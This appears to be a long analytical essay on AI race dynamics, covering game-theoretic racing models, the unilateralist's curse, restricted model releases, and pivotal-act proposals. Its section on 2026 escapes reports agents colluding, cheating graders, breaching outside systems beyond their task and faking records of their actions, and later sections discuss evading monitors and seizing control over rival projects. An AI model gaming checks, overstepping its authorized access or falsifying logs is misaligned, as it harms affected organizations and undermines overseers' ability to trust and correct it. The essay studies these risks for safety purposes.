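In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's precautions. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

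A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but its victory becomes a little more likely to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the point at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone, which is known as a Nash equilibrium. If there are n teams and nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster at that point is

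1 − µ/(e·n),

or zero if µ is at least e·n. More teams or more enmity make a disaster more likely. A higher µ makes it less likely, because when skill counts for more, a team gains less by taking risks.

There are two other versions of the model, in which teams know their own skill or everybody's. With µ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
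|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more makes things worse because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it will probably lose if it is careful, so it gambles. When everybody's skill is public, the risk depends on the gap between the best team and the second best. With maximum enmity, the leader's precautions equal its lead, up to the maximum of 1, so a leader with a lead of 0.1 drops nearly all its precautions.

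In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research was closest to the first version, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Today, companies publish their models' test results and are often only months apart, so the situation looks more like the last version, with the leader only slightly ahead.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

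Reducing enmity lowers the risk of disaster in every version of the model. For five teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, with µ at 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. By this reasoning, entering a race by telling people that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, as Musk did in private about DeepMind, makes disaster more likely.

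In the model, a new entrant often raises r′, but this result can't settle the dispute over the race to the top. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, while Amodei claims that they also attract the people and customers a company needs to win. Every team in the model also has the same attitude to risk, which leaves out the careful entrant that the argument for controlled development is about.

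The model also leaves out the danger that worried Altman and Musk, which was that one company would have far too much power. On the model's assumptions, a team with no rivals has no reason to drop any precautions, so the safest outcome would have been to leave AI to DeepMind. Merging teams may make an accident less likely, but it also concentrates power by leaving fewer people in charge of the result.

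### Why every competitor may think itself the safest

OpenAI's founders thought they could be trusted with AGI more than Google could. Anthropic's founders thought the same about OpenAI, and Musk came to distrust both Google and OpenAI. Even if five companies each sincerely believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how people who all want the best for the world can still do harm when any one of them can act alone. Suppose that five actors could each start a project that would do more harm than good. Each judges the project independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would do good. The project goes ahead if even one of them makes that mistake. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least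 one goes ahead is about 41%. With twenty actors, it would be about 88%.

None of the five has to be selfish or unusually reckless. The most optimistic of them decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more optimistic its most optimistic member is likely to be. This resembles the winner's curse in economics, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

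One example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this but hadn't. He reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another possible example is Rotblat's decision to confide in colleagues when the war began, which by this account set off the British bomb project.

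Founding an AI company doesn't fit the model exactly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, while each founder believes that the outcome depends on who does. But each founder still has to estimate s and r′, and those who most underestimate the danger of their own system, or the effect of their entry on everyone else, are the most likely to enter. So the people who run frontier AI companies have partly been selected for how careful they expected to be.

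Founders of AI companies know far more about their own companies than about their rivals. A founder knows about every model the company delayed and every meeting where someone raised a concern, but mostly sees a rival's releases and accidents, and so can easily conclude that the rival is careless. A founder also stands to become very rich and influential by deciding to build, which is a good reason to re-examine that decision, though it doesn't make it wrong.

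The 41% probably overstates the danger in one way, because the mistakes of these companies' founders were not independent. The founders read many of the same books and often knew one another. If all five would make the same mistake or none would, the chance of a mistake is still 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so. They could share their information first, demand a higher expected benefit the more people could act, or hold a vote and accept the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

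Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a good deal of progress has come from people who ignored everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the hopelessness of the American position in Vietnam, though he would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this admission as a reason to reject Bostrom and colleagues' advice. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often too deferential, so a tendency to act alone may have been a useful correction.

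The objection seems weaker for AI than for leaked documents. Any damage from a mistake by Ellsberg was limited, and other people could see it and argue about it. But if the founder of an AI company is wrong about a system that nobody can switch off, there may be no chance to learn from the mistake.

### Is it really inevitable?

The same arithmetic also supports the founders' case. If twenty actors could build a dangerous AI and any one of them might decide to, somebody probably will, even if the others refrain. Bostrom and colleagues note that a single actor can also block something, as when one country spoils a treaty that needs everyone's agreement. A would-be founder can accept all of this and conclude that somebody is bound to build it, but should also consider that they may be the overconfident actor who does.

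Even if someone is certain to build superintelligence one day, that is not a reason to build it this year, because the timing affects the risk. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. By his reasoning, a company that brings that moment forward by a year does harm.

He argues in his defense that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it applies less well to governments, which could have used the extra years to write laws and train inspectors.

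"Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," Karpf writes. He argues that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his fears, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

In 2015 Altman thought he needed a few dozen researchers, but OpenAI's leaders soon realized they would need billions of dollars for computing power. A technology that needs so much capital is easier to regulate than one that a few clever people could build in a garage. But it also attracts investors who expect a return, and they will resist regulation.

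In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, criticized as "lazy" the view in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is how to develop it safely, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thought a good future would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He noted that Meta had delayed a model for months, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted all companies to use most of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of making AI that improves itself.

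Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of Wang's essay but pointed out, according to Common Dreams, that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should intervene. Fithian proposed that training of new frontier models stop immediately and that a deal be negotiated with China to make the halt international.

Wang's position is not necessarily hypocritical. Any one company can do little about what the others will do. If Meta stopped tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would almost certainly continue. But all the companies together, or a government that can make rules for them, still have a choice about whether development continues. People who call it inevitable often confuse these two cases.

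Amodei calls a pause infeasible without saying exactly who would have to pause. Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause by America or Anthropic that China would not join, and wants him to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. The bill that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026 would test the claim in the United States. It would ban superintelligent systems, create a federal agency to oversee the technology, and pause advanced AI development until there were safety regulations. President Trump rejected even a slowdown that month, and Chinese critics called the idea a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reports. That makes a general pause look unlikely for now. But these obstacles are political, and politicians can change their minds or lose elections.

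The belief that AI is inevitable can also help to make it so. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the others would hold back if a careful company stayed out, perhaps because governments would have time to agree on a ban. If the others' systems would carry a 20% risk once built, r is 60% of that, or 12%. Now suppose the company announces that nobody can stop AI and joins the race. If this persuades the others to go ahead, r′ is the full 20%. The total risk with the company in the race is still 17%, but the risk if it stayed out was 12%, so joining makes things worse. The company might never find out, because its rivals would be building AI just as it had predicted.

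The belief that someone will build a technology anyway can make it more likely to be built. Investors fund it because they are sure it is coming. Researchers who would have refused to work on it decide that they may as well do it carefully, and politicians see no point in restricting something they expect to happen regardless. Each company's haste convinces the others that they were right to hurry. But the fact that people act as if they are in a race doesn't show that winning would benefit them. Grace, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares the situation to a group of champions playing chess with great determination when all the prizes are for checkers.

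Belief explains only part of this. DeepMind was working on AGI before Altman wrote to Musk, and it had Google's money. If OpenAI had never existed, someone would probably still have built large AI models, though perhaps later and with fewer competitors. The claim that someone will build it anyway was a reasonable guess in 2015, and for a single company deciding today, it is close to certain unless governments act.

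But leaving a race doesn't necessarily undo the effects of joining it. The company whose arrival raised the others' risk from 20% to 25%, and the total risk to 20.5%, should have stayed out. If it leaves now, its rivals will keep the methods it published and hire many of its staff, so their risk may well stay at 25%. A company that was wrong to join can therefore be right, a few years later, to say that leaving would make things worse. The solution is a rule that slows its rivals as well, which the company can ask for but can't impose by itself.

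## Whether a dangerous system can be kept under control and in few hands

A careful company can make a race safer only if it can control what it builds. Building AI in a "controlled form" can mean four things: limiting what the system can do, isolating it from the outside world, training it to have aims that make it safe, or letting only chosen people use it. Each guards against a different danger, and a developer can succeed at one while failing at another.

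### Four meanings of control

A system with limited abilities can't do much damage even if it escapes or a criminal gets hold of it. But its limits are hard to find, because they depend partly on what people attach to the model. Drew Dennison of the software security company Semgrep says in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the biggest differences in his company's tests came from giving a model better tools and direction, not from switching models. A test of one copy also doesn't show what hundreds of copies can do together. A model that finds software flaws for people repairing them can find the same flaws for a thief. Because useful abilities are often dangerous in this way, a system weak enough to be safe may also be too weak to stop anyone else.

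Drexler wanted nanotechnology to be kept isolated. Isolating an AI system protects outsiders whatever the system's goals are, so the developer doesn't have to understand them. But people have to give the system tasks and get results back, and it could escape through any connection that makes it useful. Isolation also mostly ends when the developer starts selling the model.

Alignment would protect people even from a powerful system with full access to the internet. However, developers have no reliable way to confirm they have achieved it, and a system with good aims can still do harm if it misunderstands its situation. Alignment also doesn't protect people from the developer, because a system that does exactly what its owner intends will help a bad owner too. Exclusive access to such a system could therefore be a route to a coup.

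Restricted access protects against misuse by outsiders, but not against misuse by approved users or a system that acts against its users' wishes. It also fails if someone steals the model or a rival builds one that is just as capable.

To find out what a model can do, developers often switch off the safeguards that would normally make it refuse and rely on isolation to keep the test harmless. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic found that this isolation had failed.

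### The escapes of 2026

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack that breached Hugging Face.

The agents don't seem to have been trying to get free. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve, and they looked for ways to fool the program that marked their work. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they expected the program to check how they got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the program made no such check, so the agents had no need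 to break into Hugging Face.

Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that they should not harm real infrastructure without authorization, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A model that is cautious when it works alone may not stay cautious among hundreds of copies that urge one another on.

OpenAI also had warnings. Its agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, and one of its teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. But the managers who handled an outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Staff repaired the affected service and resumed the tests, and within days the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before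 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Better barriers would have helped, and so would communication between the two teams.

The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The models did not need to escape, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. The earliest case dated from April, and neither of the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

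The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing harmful software would be wrong if the internet was real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and the software ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

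Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models to attack and misinformed them about where they were. That seems fair for most of what happened, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, even if, as Anthropic says, the model assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

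### What the escapes say about stronger systems

Neither company fully lost control of its models. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it stopped the runs and locked away the model that was mainly responsible. Both companies were also testing models on hacking, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in 23,500. So we can infer little from the incidents about how often a model would do such things in ordinary office work.

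These cases are also weak evidence about whether models are getting better or worse. Anthropic's newest model behaved best, but the company warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but this is an untested extrapolation.

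Still, the incidents make it harder to believe that isolation alone could contain a much more capable system. These agents found previously unknown flaws, and they only had to get past the people watching them in July. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

Monitoring also has limits, partly because people who need AI to find out what other AI has done have to trust at least one of the two. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

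Developers can reply that they rely on more than one barrier, but the failure of one barrier can make the failure of another more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment and isolation each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both happen together one time in a hundred. But a badly aligned system is the one most likely to look for holes in its isolation. If such a system gets out half the time, both barriers fail one time in twenty, five times as often.

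### Releasing a model to a chosen few

The best example of restricted access is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but didn't put on general sale. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

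Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that priority goes to companies that the internet depends on and to maintainers of open-source software, whose work affects hundreds of millions of people.

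Anthropic itself decided who could use the model. It had discussed the model with American officials. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #2* that many senior officials had kept insisting such a thing would never happen, so industry had to deal with the problem alone. He thinks every alternative to a limited release was vastly worse.

Outsiders got around the restriction almost at once. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private online forum got access that same month through a system meant for Anthropic's outside vendors. Being able to use the model is much less serious than having a copy of it, since Anthropic can cut off a user. But every new partner or vendor is another place where access can leak, and the program has grown. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June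 the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

The US government then helped decide who could use the model. It restricted the next version, Mythos 5, with an export control directive, which it had lifted by July. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for a set of American organizations after the government approved. A later version, Mythos 5.1, still went only to a small set of vetted organizations. Anthropic had chosen the first users itself, but within a few months it needed permission to serve some of them. A company that plans to keep a powerful system under careful control can't assume that it will keep that control itself.

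OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities instead of the whole model. It classed Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of danger in cybersecurity. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but the company plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through its Daybreak program. That program had already reserved an earlier model's strongest defensive abilities for approved users. Restricting only some abilities lets many more people benefit from the model, but it also leaves the dangerous abilities in a product on general sale, so the public's safety depends on the refusals working.

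Limiting who may use a model does not necessarily limit what the model does. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners, yet its software ran on 15 strangers' systems.

### How long exclusivity lasts

Some people doubted from the start that Mythos Preview was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the security company AISLE gave eight other models the code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found it, including a small open model that costs very little to run. But AISLE had shown them where to look, which is a large part of the work. Results on another flaw varied widely among models.

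SC Media reports that within about three months, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also restricted its model's strongest abilities, so they remained in few hands, though more than one company now had them.

Open weights are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to restrict access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private, and nobody can undo the release. Several organizations therefore estimate how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, using an index that combines many tests of ability. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, looked only at hacking and put the lag at four to seven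 months. The newest figure, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the tests differ. AISI earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its methods the gap had narrowed. Its two figures for 2026 come from different kinds of test. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and about seven months behind on long simulated attacks, which are closer to what a real attacker has to do. AISI tested fewer long attacks, so it trusts that comparison less.

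It also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, was out by September. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the model crosses the ability threshold that Mythos Preview set. If he is right, the ability that Anthropic restricted in April was available to anyone within six months.

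These lags are measured between public announcements, so a company that tests a model privately for several months has a longer lead than the figures indicate, at least over rivals that announce their models as soon as they finish them.

### What six months is good for

A company that always stays six months ahead has each new ability to itself for only six months. That may be enough to win customers, but a company that plans to use its lead to protect the world has to finish some protective work in that time.

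Suppose open models will match a restricted model in six months, and defenders need three months to find and repair the worst flaws. Everyone who uses the software then has three months to install the repairs. If open models catch up in four months, users have only one. Many hospitals and small firms would not manage that. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

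A plan to prevent anyone else from ever building superintelligence is much more demanding, because the work has no end date. The leader would have to achieve something lasting in a few months or stop its rivals from catching up. The plan could still work if rivals were only a short way behind, but it would depend on a runaway acceleration in AI research and on the leader reaching it first.

Theft could end the lead at any moment. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it gets the model without paying to train it, much as the Soviet Union got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from spies. The thief would still need computers to run the model and researchers to improve it, but the lag for that model would fall from months to the time it takes to copy the file. If the chance of theft were 5% a month (another invented number), the chance of losing the weights within six months would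 be about 26%.

Thieves therefore have more time to steal a model if it is kept secret for longer, and more places to try if more defenders have it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights, and it expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

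### Whether imperfect control is better than none

A careful developer's efforts can still help. If someone was going to build a model like Mythos Preview in 2026 anyway, it was better for defenders to get it several months early than for everyone to get it on the same day. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found are real, and attackers could have found them first, though each flaw still had to be repaired after it was found.

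It is harder to say how much harm the restriction prevented. Lambert wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open model in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little seemed to have changed. By the end of October, after a wave of critical flaws and reported hacks that people called "Black October", he was nervous about this view but largely stood by it. If the damage stays modest, that could be because the danger was exaggerated or because defenders used their head start well, and it would be hard to tell which from outside.

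Early access also helps only the defenders who get it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself in July. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

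I think the case for imperfect control is good as long as people can recover from its failures. Companies can change stolen passwords, rebuild servers and repair software, and they learn something about the next model from each failure. A developer that contains its system nine times out of ten is then clearly better than one that doesn't try. But if a system could prevent people from switching it off, they might not recover from even one failure. A careful developer would need to know in advance that its controls work, and the companies that ran the tests in 2026 believed that theirs did.

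## Using a lead in AI to stop every other project

A developer that can control its own AI system has protected the world from that system, but not from systems built by others. To stop the other projects, it has to use its lead to gain power over them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how large such a lead would have to be, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, asked what the leader should do with it.

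### How large a lead is enough

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term "decisive strategic advantage" well known. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a superiority that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. Whether a technology gives that advantage depends on the opposition, so one that could have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

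Whether AI could give anyone such a lead depends mostly on how far behind the nearest rival is and how long AI takes to get from human ability to superintelligence. In six Cold War technology races that Bostrom looked at, the gap between the superpowers ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to about 60 months, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The leader will almost certainly reach superintelligence before anyone else starts the step from human ability if that step takes days or weeks, but a rival a few months behind will be nearly level throughout if it takes decades.

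Bostrom also works through an intermediate case. Suppose the step to superintelligence takes a year and the rival is six months behind. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the system. Then the system does most of it, and becomes superintelligent in three more months. The leader therefore has a superintelligence in month 12, while people are still doing most of the work on the rival's system until month 15.

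Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could disable the competing projects within three months. The result would be what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democracy, a tyranny, an AI or a set of global rules with the means to enforce them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was less sure. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online discussion of the book, he considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would account for only a modest part of the world's output. This point is weaker now because AI companies have grown a great deal. A company that spends $50 billion a year would need to become only 200 times as productive to reach that same size.

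Another reader objected that a project needn't outproduce the world if it can steal from it or only has to defeat its armies. Christiano replied that governments would more likely confiscate a very rich firm's property than let it rob everyone else. He made an exception for sudden changes in which resources matter. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company's share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01% to 90%. Without a rapid jump of some kind, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

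The discussion also covered Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Skeptics pointed out that smallpox and large numbers of local allies helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, answered that an AI could find human allies too. That seems right, but the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, and a developer with rivals a few months behind would have much less time.

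### Why the effect has to last

Yudkowsky thinks the leader should perform a pivotal act. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Pivotal act* defines this as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The extreme timescale is meant to stop people from stretching the term. People can claim that almost any research helps with AI safety somehow, and a cure for cancer would do great good, but neither would change the danger from AI very much. In practice, most people use the term to mean shutting down every other AI project.

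Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards that contains a few aces. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, a black ace is one that destroys us, and dealing continues until an ace appears. Slowing the deal by 1% changes nothing important, but a card that permanently kept aces from appearing would make an important difference, as would one that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90%.

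Stopping every other project for a short time isn't enough to lower the risk much. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance (an invented number) that somebody releases an AI that destroys the world. The chance of this happening within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a careful group stops everyone else for one of those years and then lets them start again, the chance falls only to about 62%. To make a real difference, the group has to keep the others stopped or use the year to reduce the annual risk.

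Some people argue that because one careless project is enough to destroy the world, someone must stop them all. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. He expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stops everywhere. On this view, whoever gets there first has to stop the others while few have caught up.

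### Too weak to help or too strong to be harmless

His usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He says that he doesn't advocate this, and that it would take slightly more power than is needed to stop other AI projects. He chose it because the acts he thinks would work are all too far outside respectable opinion to discuss.

The example leads to a dilemma for anyone who hopes to build a limited version of AGI and use it to stop other projects. A system that can't do much is safe, but it also can't prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Stopping other projects means defeating people who don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the group trying to stop them. If people could do that without AI, they could do it today, so the AI has to do something that its builders couldn't work out how to do.

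An ability of that kind is hard to confine to one purpose. A system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the skill is the same. Likewise, a system that can design machines to find and destroy every GPU can probably design machines to kill people. Its builders are therefore running something that could kill everyone, and they are safe only if they have succeeded in giving it goals that don't lead it to do so. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design actively prevents a meltdown.

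Developers also can't practice an act like burning all the GPUs, because people would notice the first failed attempt. They can train weaker systems on millions of attempts at harmless tasks, but the safety that the system learned in training has to carry over to a situation unlike anything it was trained on.

If Yudkowsky is right, most of the usual ways to control an AI would not work here. Limiting the system's abilities would make it useless, isolation has to end when it acts on the outside world, and restricting who may give it orders doesn't help if it disobeys them. Its builders would have to rely on alignment. The hope described on Arbital is for an AI that carries out one enormous task and otherwise does as little as possible, which might be easier to align than one that has to understand everything people value. Even then, Yudkowsky's standard is lower than most people would expect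 of a careful builder. He writes that he would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, since he thinks the present course kills everyone.

The dilemma assumes that useful and dangerous abilities grow together. One participant in the debate hoped for an AI that would be superhuman at designing molecular machines but no better than a person at hacking or persuasion. Today's models do have uneven abilities, but a system that has to deploy its machines worldwide against resistance needs more than engineering skill.

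A better objection is that the AI doesn't have to supply all the power. Another participant observed that a plan can make up for weak technology with political strength.

A government that controls chip factories could stop many projects with modest AI, or with none. The dilemma is therefore much harder to escape for a small private group, whose only power is its AI system.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

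In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticizes an argument he had heard from dozens of people. Its first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully. Its second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

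Critch accepts both premises, except that he would say "the world", not "the group", lets the others continue. He thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, because the company doesn't have to do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, it will probably have other abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had no strong opinion, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

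His other objection concerns the years before the act, when a company that plans to use force needs employees who are willing to use it, or at least to tolerate it. He uses "force" to mean methods that violate property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt, such as hacking, sabotage by tiny robots, mass propaganda and threats. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch's sequel, notes that a chief executive might well be nervous about employees who accept such methods, because one of them could leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for what they see as the greater good.

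As the company grows, its staff know one another less well, and new people who question the plan start to look like potential traitors. Other institutions become reluctant to work with it. Keeping the plan secret is unlikely to solve this, because people change jobs and talk. Secrecy would also make it hard for the company to invite outsiders to check its work.

Rivals who learn of the plan have reason to fear for their property, and for their lives if the sabotage goes wrong. They also have more reason to finish first. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this increases enmity, which makes every team cut its precautions. If the company wins, its staff will feel pressure to act before anyone can defend against them, when they should be checking whether their system is safe.

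These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a company that went through all this. In 2022 he thought that none of the successful AI companies had such a plan. But OpenAI's early history suggests he is right about the effect of fear. Musk's suspicion that DeepMind would use AGI to rule the world helped create a competitor, whether or not DeepMind intended to do so.

### Would outsiders really help?

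John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The world still hasn't banned it, despite plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation. The dangers of a plague are also much easier to understand than those of AI, and there is far less money in making viruses. He thought Critch had listed problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of persuading every major government. In his view, a group that aims to act alone is many times more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others respond.

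Critch answered that Wentworth was again judging the act without the intentions that lead up to it. Neither produced an estimate that would settle the disagreement. Wentworth's comparison also covers only whether somebody succeeds in carrying out the act, and doing so with a badly aligned AI would cause the catastrophe the act was supposed to prevent.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos got the American government involved, as Critch would expect, but a voluntary accord falls far short of the worldwide prohibition that Wentworth doubted.

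Scott Alexander took a position between the two. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was probably a bad idea, but thought that good people who found themselves able to commit one should do so. He argued that this norm wouldn't speed up a race, because good people should be equally happy for any other good person to do it. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased when they weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting.

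The unilateralist's curse is one such reason, because the most overconfident team would probably act first. The founders of today's AI companies also seem unlikely to agree on who the good people are.

### A pivot without a single actor

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency by destroying hardware, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to plan this. His alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each contribute part of the change.

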